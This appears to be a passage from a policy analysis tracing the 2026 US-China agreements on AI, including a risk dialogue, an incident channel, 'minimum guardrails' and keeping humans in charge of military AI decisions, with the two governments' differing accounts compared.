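The two governments put their main AI agreement in writing at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, set the next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese version of the agreement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), closely matches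 the American one, and neither mentions slowing down.

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version still uses "AI". The difference is small, but it is a reason for caution about agreements that only one government has described. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying the talks must not turn into "a globalist scheme of control".

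Officials were slow to work out the details. Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

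Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump told leaders at the summit that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that he and Xi agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described these guardrails as a minimum.

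The published Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or an agreement on military AI.

The report of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how this would work. If the agreement is real, it is a form of matching, since both militaries would accept the same limit. But it would restrict how they use AI, not how fast either country develops it.

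Neither government has officially named a condition for slowing down. Bessent's remark about a pause in September implied a matching condition, and in its post CCTV asked the United States to regulate its own companies first. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Trump has resisted any slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models, but he did not offer to use any of that lead for caution, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
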